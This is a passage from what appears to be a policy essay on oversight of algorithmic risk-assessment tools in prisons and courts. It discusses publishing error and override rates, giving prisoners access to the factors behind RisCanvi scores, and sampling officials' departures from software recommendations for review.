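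Managers could find such patterns in totals for closed cases, without seeing alerts in open ones. Signs of bribery could go to an investigator outside the official's chain of command. If managers get individual alerts, the system should also log how they respond.

### Publishing override and error rates

Without published figures, a tool can stay in use for decades before outsiders learn how poorly it works. Spanish prisons also use an older program, the TVR, to help decide on temporary leave. *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (Civio, 2025) reports that the program is right only 53% to 70% of the time, depending on the risk level. Just 62 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the sample used to design the program were women.

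RisCanvi shows why outside checks matter even after experts have looked at a tool. Around 2021, Carlos Castillo told AlgorithmWatch that he had not found it inaccurate or biased. By 2026, his paper with Singh cited external audits which found that the tool missed many reoffenders and that its false alarms differed significantly between Spaniards and foreigners.

Measuring errors can take a lot of work. For example, a released prisoner may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence, which isn't reoffending. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules on reoffending into a program and corrected it until its labels matched those of specialists. This gave them usable data on 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. Courts would find this harder, because lawyers would have to judge whether each sentence was right.

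Published rates can also become targets. If a ministry praised agencies for low override rates, staff would learn to accept the software's recommendations. Publishing error rates for both accepted and rejected recommendations would reduce this risk, because an agency that accepted every recommendation would have to show how often those recommendations were wrong.

### Giving the affected person access

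Lim and Akdemir suggest that Chinese courts should give the parties a summary of the main factors behind a recommendation and let them object before the decision. The thief could then point to the receipt. The AI Act provides part of this. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, but an explanation after the decision is less useful than a chance to correct the file beforehand.

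There is little direct evidence on how many errors such access would catch. It would take time, and people without a lawyer might struggle to use a list of 43 factors. Agencies may also object that people would learn to give answers that lower their score. This problem is limited for RisCanvi, because 20 of its 43 factors are fixed, such as the age at which someone first committed a crime. Some of the others, such as education, are things the prison wants people to improve.

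A prisoner with access to the model that rated them still can't see whether another model, about as accurate overall, would have rated them differently. Singh and Castillo found that such models disagree less than in the theoretical worst case, and propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk rating that any of the models produces. Some people who go on to reoffend would then get a lower rating, but nobody would stay in prison longer just because the agency had picked one of these models over another.

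### Checking departures without punishing them

Reviewing a sample of cases in which officials departed from the software's recommendation can show whether the fault lies with the software or the official. The radiologist Hugh Harvey explains in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* that if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the problem is probably the AI, but if only one does, it may be that radiologist. The sample should also include cases in which officials accepted the recommendation.

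Experts could review 200 decisions that departed from the software's recommendation and 200 that followed it, without seeing what the software had proposed. At an hour per decision, this would take 400 hours, or 50 working days. That would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 10% in each group to within about four percentage points.

A review without punishment won't stop a lazy or prejudiced official, which is a real drawback because the NBER figures suggest that poor departures may be common. Agencies could respond to honest mistakes with training and keep discipline for bribery, discrimination and repeated neglect, which would fit the idea that personal liability should require serious fault. Officials would also have to believe that they won't be punished for honest mistakes. In a Chinese court, the reviewers would probably report to the same leaders who decide on promotions,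 so a judge might reasonably keep avoiding departures.
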